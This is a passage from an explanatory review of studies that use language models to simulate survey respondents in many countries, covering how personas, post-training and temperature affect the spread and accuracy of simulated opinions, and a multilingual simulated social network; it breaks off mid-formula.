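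The same answers can still rank countries fairly well. Suppose that average trust in the police, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 8 in country A, 6 in B and 4 in C. A model gives everyone in A a 7, everyone in B a 6.5 and everyone in C a 6, plus or minus a random amount unrelated to the person. Over hundreds of respondents the random amounts average out, so the country averages come out at 7, 6.5 and 6. They correlate perfectly with the real averages, although the gaps between them are a quarter of their real size. Within each country, the correlation between the model's answers and real people's answers is 0.

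Qwen's results are similar. When Wang ran the same personas twice, 95% of the variation among simulated people in a country was random variation between runs. Two simulated Danes differed mostly because the model picks its words partly at random, and hardly at all because one was older or poorer. Country averages varied only 0.28 times as much as in the survey, and people within a country varied about 0.6 times as much. When the personas included only gender, age, year of birth and country, country averages varied 0.22 times as much as in the survey.

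Chae and colleagues found that differences between countries were instead exaggerated when the prompt named only the country. But their score can rise just because nearly everyone in a country picks the same option, whereas Wang's ratio uses only the averages.

Averaging a country's neighbours, with no language model involved, estimated its level much more accurately than Qwen did. After rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.056 for the neighbours and 0.180 for Qwen. The neighbours were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions, so misread scales can't fully explain Qwen's errors. They also ranked countries about as well, with a median correlation of 0.55. A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries therefore gains little from a model like these. Where no such data exist, Wang sees a use for simulation in exploratory rankings, on topics where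 the model has already matched other surveys.

### Beyond Europe

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for life satisfaction, using 64,000 World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries. It tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. On the ten-point scale, ordinary regression missed a person's answer by 1.37 points on average, and the language models missed by 1.57 to 1.80. As in Europe, the regression had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers.

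The study also estimated how much more or less satisfied people in each country are than their income, health, work and other circumstances would suggest. In the survey, these country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points relative to the United States. The models understated the differences, with most predicted effects between −0.5 and +0.5, although every prompt stated the country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models gave those countries effects that were near zero or negative.

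Errors tended to be larger for poorer countries with less internet access. Jian and colleagues found the same tendency in nine older open models across 59 countries, with results for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq among the least accurate. In Wang's European data, average errors were similar across countries. European countries may differ too little in wealth and internet use to show the pattern.

A model can score well on Chinese survey data even when its simulation is crude. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B answer as 2,457 participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies and 2,000 participants in Zuobiao, a Chinese online survey. A fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, gave too many unusable replies. On the Chinese question of whether a rich person deserves better medical services,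 Qwen matched 55% of low-income respondents. The other three models matched between 11% and 14%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

But Qwen had given the same answer for all but one of the 878 low-income personas (99.89%), so its score was simply the share of low-income respondents who held that view. It also gave one answer for 96% of the personas without a college degree. On abortion in the United States, DeepSeek-V3 matched 65% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, whereas GPT-4o matched 22% and 60%. A model's overall score could therefore depend heavily on which party's supporters it simulated well.

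Qi and colleagues found no general advantage for Chinese-made models in simulating Chinese opinion, and switching the prompts to Chinese did not help consistently. More than four fifths of their Chinese sample had a college degree, so it doesn't represent the country well. The comparison between models doesn't depend on a representative sample, because all the models were tested on the same respondents.

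*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated and real South Korean answers to eight two-option questions, using personas with different amounts of detail. With no persona, the simulation missed the real percentage by 41 points on average. The words "Korean citizen" reduced the error only to 39 points, while demographic details reduced it to 30 and a full persona left it at 31. Here demographics helped more than nationality, the reverse of Wang's result. But the two tests measure different things, and naming a country can improve its place in a ranking of thirty while leaving its percentages badly wrong. On one question about balancing work and family, every simulated Korean in all four versions chose the same answer, which 61% chose in the survey.

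### Newer and larger models

Wang's two models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are weak by current standards. Several groups have tested much stronger models on parts of the same problem.

Newer models do well at placing whole countries on the cultural map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on the ten cultural-map questions for 40 countries. The models generally placed countries close to their positions in the latest survey. They estimated percentages directly, without personas, which may explain part of their success. A model that can state the distribution of opinion in Kenya may still fail to reproduce it when it plays a thousand Kenyans one at a time.

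The predictions still vary too little from person to person. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the life-satisfaction exercise in September 2026 with 93,901 people in 66 countries and six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers among people in the same income group, pooled over all countries. Gemini's predictions came closest to the human spread.

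The models got the pattern of that variation largely right. Poor people differ from one another in life satisfaction more than better-off people do, and all six models reproduced this. In the survey, the spread in the lowest income group is about 45% above average. Claude's average spread was much smaller, but its spread in the lowest income group was 58% above that average. The pattern survived when Powdthavee removed income from Claude's personas, so the model must have recovered it from other details such as work and hardship. These personas were far more detailed than Wang's and included dozens of the respondents' own answers on topics such as trust, religion and how much control they felt over their lives. Given this much detail, recent models clearly respond to differences between people.

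The agents are less accurate about particular people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers, then compared what was left. This removes the credit a model gets for knowing that, say, most people favour a policy. In their main set of studies, GPT-4.1's predictions, based on a full record of each person's earlier answers, accounted for 4.4% of the remaining variation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

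Part of that variation is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice. But when participants from the same pool answered a set of questions again about four weeks later, roughly 61% of the variation was stable, which left plenty to predict. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody scored higher than the models on ordinary accuracy. Ahn and colleagues did not compare countries, but a country average can hide the same weakness.

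None of these studies repeats Wang's procedure of adding and removing persona blocks across many countries, so it is unknown whether the country's name still accounts for nearly all of the persona's effect in a model such as GPT-5.5. The results on life satisfaction give some reason to expect that personal details now matter more.

### Knowledge or stereotype

A model that gives simulated Finns high trust in the police may have learned this from reports of survey results or from the general reputation of Nordic countries. Where the reputation is accurate, both sources lead to the same answer, and Wang says the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

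Wang's evidence suggests that Qwen relied more on countries' reputations than on learned survey figures. Qwen made the gaps between countries too small and every country's average too high, which would not be expected if it had learned the figures. It ranked countries best on questions about institutions and well-being, which people write about a great deal, whereas few texts compare how safe Europeans feel walking home after dark. Wang compares this with research in which people agreed about the character of different nations, but their views did not match the traits that the populations reported.

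The argument from compression is probably weaker than it looks. The test with worded scales showed that a model can associate a country with the right attitude and still express it badly, so a model that gives wrong numbers may still have the knowledge. It would be more informative to test countries whose survey results differ from their reputation. The Russian answer on premarital sex is one such case, and the 2023 model followed the reputation.

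Some errors fit neither account. Over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the models that Jian and colleagues tested, gave about 40% for both countries. A stereotype of Iraq would surely have included strong family ties, so the model seems to have given a default answer regardless of country.

In principle, change over time is another way to tell the two apart, because a reputation can outlast the facts behind it. Daryani and colleagues found that when a prompt named a country but no year, the models' picture of it was several years behind the latest survey. Across survey years, the models also understated change in countries that had changed, overstated it in countries that had hardly changed, and rarely reproduced reversals. An outdated reputation would produce such a lag, but so would accurate knowledge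 of older surveys, which have had longer to spread through the text that models learn from.

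## Why one model's simulated people think alike

Even recent models vary their answers too little from one simulated person to the next. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues reported in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that simulated answers varied less than real ones, even when the personas included demographic profiles. This makes the results look more certain than they should, because the margin of error shrinks when respondents agree. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) examines ratings from 0 to 100 that GPT-3.5 gave while playing participants in the American National Election Studies. Confidence intervals calculated as if these were real answers contained the true average in only 3% of cases.

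### What training rewards

Suppose 60% of the people who fit a persona answer yes to a question and the rest answer no. A faithful simulation would produce a yes 60% of the time. Whether a model learns to do this depends on how developers score it during training.

In the first stage of training, which produces what developers call the base model, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

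−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, so this stage favors the right spread of answers.

Now suppose that the score is the share of individual answers the model gets right. If it says yes a fraction q of the time, it is right this often:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

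The score is highest at q = 1, where every simulated person says yes and the answers have no spread. This gets 60% of the answers right, compared with 52% for the faithful simulation.

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) also blame the first stage of training. (This is not the Wang who wrote the European study.) They argue that a penalty based on likelihood favors more probable text and so erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women. Ziaei similarly argues that the penalty pushes a model toward the average answer for each persona. Squared error would do that, but the logarithmic penalty also rises when a model rules out the minority's answer. The argument is stronger when researchers keep only the model's most likely answer, as they often do.

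Post-training is a more likely cause. Its usual first step, instruction tuning, keeps the logarithmic penalty but applies it to example requests that typically come with one good reply each. A model probably fits such examples best by concentrating on one reply. Later steps often reward the preferred answer directly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Ziaei used DPO to tune models on survey data, with a respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different answer from someone else as the rejected one. In the example, "yes" wins 60% of such pairs. The method's mathematical optimum multiplies the model's original odds of "yes" against "no" by

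(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the odds grow about 3,300-fold. One pass over the data, as in this study, need not get anywhere near that far. Still, the direction is clear, and a modest majority among people becomes near-unanimity in the model.

A reward can favor the most common answer by accident. In another run, Ziaei tried to preserve the spread of answers by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among real respondents in the same country. But the most common answer always earns the highest reward, so a model maximizes its reward by giving only that answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while the spread ratio (the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one) fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

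### From base model to survey-tuned model

These runs were part of a comparison of sixteen models on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, drawn from twelve countries. Five of the models were versions that Ziaei had given extra training on survey data, and the other eleven were untuned. The six test questions covered the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, homosexuality, and violence against wives. Each persona gave a person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on the two dimensions of the cultural map in about 60 words.

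Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (52.8%). Giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the sixteen models. That baseline had an advantage because it was derived from the same answers it was predicting, but it shows how well a simulation can score even if it gives everyone in a country the same answer to each question.

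Tulu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and comparing these copies shows at which stage the spread disappears.

| Model | Accuracy | Average error, in scale points | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
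| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO, then tuned on survey data | 57.9% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and added less than one point of accuracy. The next two stages changed little. Tuning on the survey then raised accuracy by 8.2 points over the DPO version and reduced the spread further, so the most accurate of the sixteen models had only half the human spread.

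A simpler task gives similar results. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For the OLMo-2 family, it was 24% in the base model, 32% after instruction tuning, and 41% and 44% after the two later stages. Extra training alone does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on material other than instructions did slightly better than its base model (17% against 20%), while the instruction-tuned version reached 54%. Most of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, since developers rarely release the base versions of their largest models.

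The spread ratio of the base model in Ziaei's table makes it look like a better alternative than it is. In the main tests, Ziaei took each model's most likely answer, so identical personas always got identical answers, whereas real people who fit the same persona still disagree. By Ziaei's estimate, a perfect predictor of the average answer for each persona would therefore have a spread ratio of only about 0.31. The base model's ratio was 1.22, and all of its spread came from differences between personas, which were far larger than the survey justifies. Much of the extra spread is probably error, and the base model's answers were further from those of the actual respondents (1.12 scale points on average) than the survey-tuned model's were (0.78). The base model had the lowest Wasserstein distance of all sixteen models, but its lead over the survey-tuned model was well within the margin of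 error.

Whether a base or post-trained model is better also depends on the task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 American survey questions about economics. When the models answered as individuals, 100 times per question, every base model was closer to the survey than its post-trained version. For the largest pair, the Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.44 for the base model and 0.64 for the post-trained one. When the models instead estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, the post-trained version was closer in all three pairs, though only slightly in the smallest pair. Post-training seems to preserve a model's information about public opinion, or even make it easier to extract, while making the model worse at reproducing that opinion by answering as one person at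 a time.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model can thus exaggerate the differences between groups while making the people within each group too similar.

### Where the spread disappears

The survey-tuned Tulu model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in human answers in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. It kept 60% in China and 55% in Brazil, but only 33% in Bangladesh, 28% in Indonesia, 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the model simulated Nigerians better than Britons, because it matched 60.9% of Nigerian answers and 53.5% of British ones.

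The Llama base model showed no such gap, with an average spread ratio of 1.21 in the five Western countries and 1.22 in the other seven. After instruction tuning, the averages fell to 0.81 and 0.43. Ziaei suspects that the non-Western countries appear less often in the training text, but did not measure this. The gap was small or absent in every version of Qwen 3.5 9B.

The personas' lack of detail explains only part of the lost spread. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's spread was below that of the perfect predictor of averages, which uses only the persona, so the model's answers failed to reflect some differences that the personas did describe. In the Western countries, its spread was about twice the predictor's.

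The most extreme case was a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale where 1 means "never". The survey-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 personas, in every country where the survey had asked the question, and GPT-4o also answered 1 for everyone. Real respondents averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. According to Ziaei, post-training taught both models the socially desirable answer. However, 1 is also the most common answer, and giving it to everyone was right 79% of the time, so training for accuracy could have had the same effect. The untuned Qwen model's answers to this question varied more than people's did and were right only 18.5% of the time.

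Tuning on the worst-simulated groups may just move the problem to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B on survey data from the five demographic groups it had simulated worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, and it simulated all five groups better. But the worst-simulated groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of Americans.

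### Why a higher temperature does not restore it

A common suggestion is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. A model gives each possible token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If the scores of two answers differ by g, the odds between them are

odds = e^(g/T)

At T = 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and doubling the temperature reduces them to 1.6 to 1. But after post-training the gap can be much larger. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 on some of their tasks with GPT-4o, and a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI allowed, the odds are still 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, at which the model would probably produce mostly unrelated tokens.

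Models' answers to opinion questions show the same rigidity. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 American survey questions as five different personas, 50 times each at the usual temperature of 1. For 57% of the persona-question combinations, all 50 answers were identical. Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in two survey-tuned models. In Tulu, 3.7% of the answers changed and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. In Qwen, 7.1% changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Neither model's answer distributions came noticeably closer to the human ones. Ziaei did not test higher temperatures, though the arithmetic gives little reason to expect much from them.

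Ziaei then tried mixing in answers from a different model. For each simulated respondent, the question was randomly assigned to either the survey-tuned Tulu model (95% of the time) or the much smaller, untuned Qwen model (5%). On data not used to choose that proportion, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still far below that of any Western country.

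The mixture moves the totals in the right direction, but it does not identify which Nigerians disagree with the majority. Respondents are chosen at random to get a Qwen answer, and Qwen's answers were right only 39% of the time. Ziaei presents the method as a way to probe how deep the problem goes and does not recommend it for practical use.

In a smaller test, GPT-4o stated a probability for each option, and a program drew one answer per respondent from those probabilities. This restored the missing spread on the question about wife-beating, but overall the spread was too wide, with a ratio of 1.34. On the importance of family, where real people almost all agree, the simulated spread was twice the human one. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, though some of that fall was unavoidable with a realistic spread.

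### How much a longer persona adds

If a persona could fit many different people, adding detail should separate them. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested this with twenty fictional Americans, each described at four levels of detail. At the first level, one of them is just an elementary school teacher. At the second, she is Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The third level adds her education, income, marital status, religion and politics, and the fourth adds a life story of about 150 words.

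Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, first with no persona and then at each level. Yao also varied whether the agents answered alone or in conversation, to separate the effect of the persona from that of interaction. The results here come from single, independent answers. A language model split each reply into individual opinions, and an embedding model turned each opinion into a list of numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings had similar lists. The diversity score, shown here for four of the models, is the average distance between these lists.

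| Persona | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.535 |
| Occupation only | 0.666 | 0.610 | 0.713 | 0.576 |
| With name, age, race, sex and place | 0.685 | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| With education, income, religion and politics | 0.676 | 0.589 | 0.701 | 0.597 |
| With life story | 0.702 | 0.597 | 0.722 | 0.616 |

One sentence about a person's occupation produced at least half of the full life story's gain on every model, and more than the full gain on GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. Adding basic demographics then lowered the score on five of the seven models and removed nearly all of the gain on GPT-5.4-mini. Adding about 60 more words on income, religion and politics made almost no difference. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives also had negligible effects.

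The comparison between occupation and demographics is flawed because, in Yao's published examples, only the occupation prompt ends with an instruction to respond from that perspective. The missing instruction may explain some of the apparent harm from demographics. When people compared 42 pairs of replies, they judged the occupation version broader in 38% of cases and the demographic version broader in 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

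Yao also had no human answers to compare with, so a higher score means only that the opinions are more varied, not that real teachers or Atlantans hold them. A simulated survey needs the right mix of opinions, so the study is better evidence about what fails to add variety than about what makes a simulation realistic. It does suggest that more personas help more than longer ones. When Yao split the twenty people into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group had no close match in another, compared with about 30% for two random halves of the answers given without a persona.

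Even a model that used demographic facts perfectly would have to get most of the variation in its answers from somewhere else. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work by Hu and Collier, who found that facts such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks.

Demographic labels can even make the answers less realistic, because text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it. To test this, Wang and colleagues surveyed 3,200 people in the United States, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a group they did not belong to. They gave four models from 2023, including GPT-4, personas with sixteen identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, and compared the models' answers with the participants'. On a question about what life is like for the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity,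 using six measures of similarity on each model. Personas with impaired vision were clearly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of these comparisons, and White personas were in 23. Asked about immigration, GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

People with impaired vision presumably have opinions on immigration that have nothing to do with their eyesight, and a model that builds its answer around the label loses that variety. Wang and colleagues got somewhat more realistic answers by replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. Raising the temperature also made their free-text answers more varied within each group, but neither change removed the problem. Temperature may have helped here, and done so little for Ziaei's one-digit answers, because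 a written reply has many points where a small change in wording can change what follows.

### Whether other models would answer differently

Using a different backbone model for some of the agents may not add much variety, because different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the replies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and values near 0 mean unrelated texts. For replies from the same model to the same request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

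Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, but only to show the scale. Any two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is still about two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

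Nobody has yet measured how similar people's replies to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In the original data, 90% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, but people have favored that image since antiquity.

Neither study used personas or survey questions, so they provide little evidence on whether two models would simulate Kenyans in the same way. Ziaei's results contain one direct example. On the question about wife-beating, the survey-tuned Tulu model and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both answered "never justifiable" for every persona, so splitting the sample between them would not have added any variation.

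## A multilingual simulated society with and without foreign contact

*MASIM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first described a multilingual social network on which agents can influence one another, unlike agents questioned separately. The 2026 version renamed the framework MAWM (Multilingual Agent-based World Modeling) and added several tests. One aim is to find out whether foreign contact brings countries' opinions closer together. Foreign posts clearly changed the answers of simulated South Koreans. In simulated Japan and Zimbabwe, agents saw so few posts by foreign users that there was hardly any influence to measure.

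### Personas and questions

The personas and questions form the MAPS (Multilingual Agent Perspective Survey) dataset. The personas come from 57,647 participants in 50 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each persona lists a person's country, language, age, gender, education, occupation, religion, marital status, social class and political preference. The 300 questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues assembled from Pew and World Values Survey questions.

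Turning a survey record into a persona changes some of the facts. Zhang and colleagues describe everyone without a religious denomination as an atheist, so 20 of the 28 simulated South Koreans are atheists. The survey data give only a broad occupational group, such as sales, so the program picks a job from that group at random. Each country gets only the language its people mainly use on social media, which is English for India and Zimbabwe.

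The simulations of opinion on trade have about 100 agents each. The agents are divided among countries by share of the survey data, not population, so one simulation has 45 American, 29 Indian and 26 Japanese agents.

### One round of the simulation

In round 0, each agent writes a short bio, publishes a first post about the survey question and votes on it. In each of the next 20 rounds, it reads up to five posts, writes a new one and votes again. Before every step, the agent asks itself three questions, and its answers guide what it does.

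A recommendation system chooses the posts. As in Yao's persona study, an embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Every agent has a list too. It starts as the embedding of the agent's bio, and each round the program replaces it with a mixture of 90% old list and 10% latest post. The system then ranks other agents' posts by

score = 0.9^(age of the post in rounds) × cosine similarity between post and agent

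A post from the previous round with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.72, while one from four rounds ago with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.62. The agent gets the highest-scoring posts, and Google Translate translates the foreign ones into the agent's language.

The formula has no term for country, but it probably favors compatriots from the start. An agent's list begins with its bio, and bios tend to include many national details. One Indian agent's bio opens with "Namaste!" and mentions cricket and Indian recipes. Posts by other Indians are likely to resemble that text more closely than posts by Japanese office workers do, regardless of either group's views on trade.

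From the posts it reads, the agent draws a few takeaways and rates the importance of each between 0 and 1. Before later steps, the program puts the three best takeaways into the prompt, using

memory score = 0.5 × importance + 0.5 × 0.9^δ

where δ is the average of two numbers: the rounds since the agent formed the takeaway and the rounds since it last used it. Suppose that a takeaway of importance 1 is ten rounds old and the agent last used it two rounds ago. Then δ is 6 and the score is 0.77, enough to beat a brand-new takeaway of importance 0.4, which scores 0.70. An early impression can therefore keep affecting an agent's votes long after the post that caused it has gone.

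Some runs add news organizations, which are agents with a fixed editorial position. The program reserves at least one place in every feed for news.

The researchers had GPT-5 rate the agents' behavior from 1 to 5. Ordinary users averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 for consistency with their personas. News organizations averaged only 2.4 to 3.3 for originality because they kept repeating their earlier posts. The user ratings show only that GPT-5 rated the posts as fitting for, say, a 58-year-old Korean mechanic, not that such a mechanic would write them.

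### From votes to an attitude score

An agent votes by giving a probability to every answer option. The program then sharpens these probabilities. If r is the agent's stated probability for an option, the recorded probability d is

d = e^(r/0.25) / (sum of e^(r/0.25) over all options)

If an agent states 60%, 20% and 20%, its answer is recorded as 71%, 14% and 14%. These exact figures recur often in the published examples, so the agents evidently tend to state round numbers.

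The attitude score reduces a vote to one number. The program numbers the options from most positive to most negative, starting at 0, and takes the average weighted by probability. The trade question asks whether trade with other countries increases workers' wages, decreases them or makes no difference, which gives

score = 0 × P(increase) + 1 × P(no difference) + 2 × P(decrease)

For the agent above, the score is 0.14 + 2 × 0.14, which comes to 0.43 using the unrounded values. Without the sharpening it would have been 0.60. A country's score is the average over its agents, and a lower score means a more favorable view of trade.

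This average hides disagreement within a country. A score of 1.0 can mean everybody says trade makes no difference, or that half say "increase" and half "decrease". Real Americans are closer to the second case. *Americans, Like Many in Other Advanced Economies, Not Convinced of Trade's Benefits* (Stokes, 2018) reports that 31% of them said trade increases wages, 31% said it decreases them and 30% said it makes no difference. Their score is 1.0 if we leave out those who gave no answer.

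### Errors before any foreign contact

The researchers took the votes from runs that had no news organizations and only within-country contact, and compared them with surveys. The table gives the root mean square error for each country, averaged over three runs. The largest possible error is 0.82 for the trade question and 0.71 for Zimbabwe, whose question has four options.

| Country | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
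|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.421 | 0.446 | 0.410 |
| Japan | 0.229 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.347 | 0.230 |
| United States | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.267 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| South Korea | 0.039 | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Brazil | 0.174 | 0.411 | 0.467 | 0.499 | 0.512 |
| Peru | 0.169 | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.454 | 0.389 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.357 | 0.118 | 0.183 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest error everywhere except Japan, so Zhang and colleagues used it for all the contact experiments. They suggest that its training gave it stronger opinions than the other models. That may be true of opinions on trade, but it doesn't hold in general. When asked whether the gap between rich and poor is a problem, GPT-4o-mini was closer to the survey than Maverick in all three countries tested.

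A useful comparison is a guess that gives each option the same share. Pew asked the trade question in 2014 and 2018. In 2018, Stokes reports, 15% of Japanese people said that trade increases wages, 35% that it decreases them and 45% that it makes no difference. Giving each option a third would miss those answers by 0.13, and the 2014 answers by 0.16. Maverick's error for Japan was 0.23. (The human figures for Peru are probably from the older survey. Pew Research Center (2014) included Peru among its 44 countries, but the 2018 survey of 27 countries did not.)

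Part of the error comes from the sharpening step. The researchers recalculated the errors with five values of its temperature, from 0.25 to 2, where higher values push every vote toward an even split. In all three cases, the value they originally used, 0.25, gave the largest error. For South Korea, Brazil and Peru together, the error fell from 0.142 to 0.072 when the temperature rose to 0.5. At 2, an agent that is completely certain of one option out of three counts as only 45% in favor of it, yet these nearly even votes fitted the surveys better than the ones the researchers used. They describe the effect of temperature as modest and point out that it changes nothing the agents read or write, but it does change every attitude score they report.

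### Native languages and English

The researchers used the same runs to test the effect of language. They simulated 21 non-English-speaking countries twice, once with agents writing in their national language and once in English, and compared both with the survey answers on trade. The native-language agents were closer to the survey in 13 of the 21 countries. The largest gains, up to 0.18, were for languages such as Ukrainian, Thai, Arabic and Bengali. The English-writing agents were closer almost only in Spanish-speaking countries, by at most 0.11.

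The count alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 21 tosses about 19% of the time. The pattern is more persuasive, because models are trained on less text in Thai or Bengali than in Spanish, and a model that writes in those languages may draw more on what their speakers have written. Still, the test used a single question. For 17 of the countries the backbone was GPT-4o-mini. Its errors on that question were between 0.35 and 0.50 in the other four countries, so a gain of 0.18 could still leave the simulation far from the survey.

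A further experiment held language constant and varied the country. It used Argentina, Bolivia and Peru, which all have Spanish-speaking agents. The researchers reasoned that Peru's population combines European ancestry, which predominates in Argentina, with Indigenous ancestry, which predominates in Bolivia. If the agents reflect culture as well as language, a mixed group of Argentines and Bolivians should sound like Peruvians. (They would have preferred Spain to Argentina, but MAPS has no Spanish personas.)

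The researchers simulated 50 agents per country, then let the Argentine and Bolivian agents talk to each other. They compared the average embedding of each group's posts with Peru's. On the trade question, the cosine distance was 0.080 for Argentina alone, 0.071 for Bolivia alone and 0.050 for the two in contact. The mixed group was also closest to Peru on the question about rich and poor.

Simple averaging would produce much of this result. If three populations are equally far apart, the midpoint between any two is about a quarter closer to the third on this measure than either of the two is. The mixed group was between 26% and 40% closer to Peru than the Argentines and Bolivians were on average when separate. Isolating the effect of contact would require a comparison with pooled posts from Argentines and Bolivians who had never met, which the study does not report. The researchers used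 posts for this test because, they explain, votes carry little cultural signal once the simulated populations have converged. This is a significant limitation because votes are the framework's main output.

### India, Japan and the United States

For each contact case, the researchers ran the simulation three times with foreign posts and compared those runs with the runs that had none. In the first case, Indian, Japanese and American agents discussed trade and wages together.

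Japan's score settled at about 0.5 to 0.6, close to India's. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues reported that Japan's attitudes "converge sharply toward India's after communication". They dropped that interpretation in the 2026 version because Japan's scores followed nearly the same path with and without foreign contact. Japanese agents received very few foreign posts, and almost none by round 10.

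The researchers measure this isolation with an index of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people:

index = (p − q) / (1 − q)

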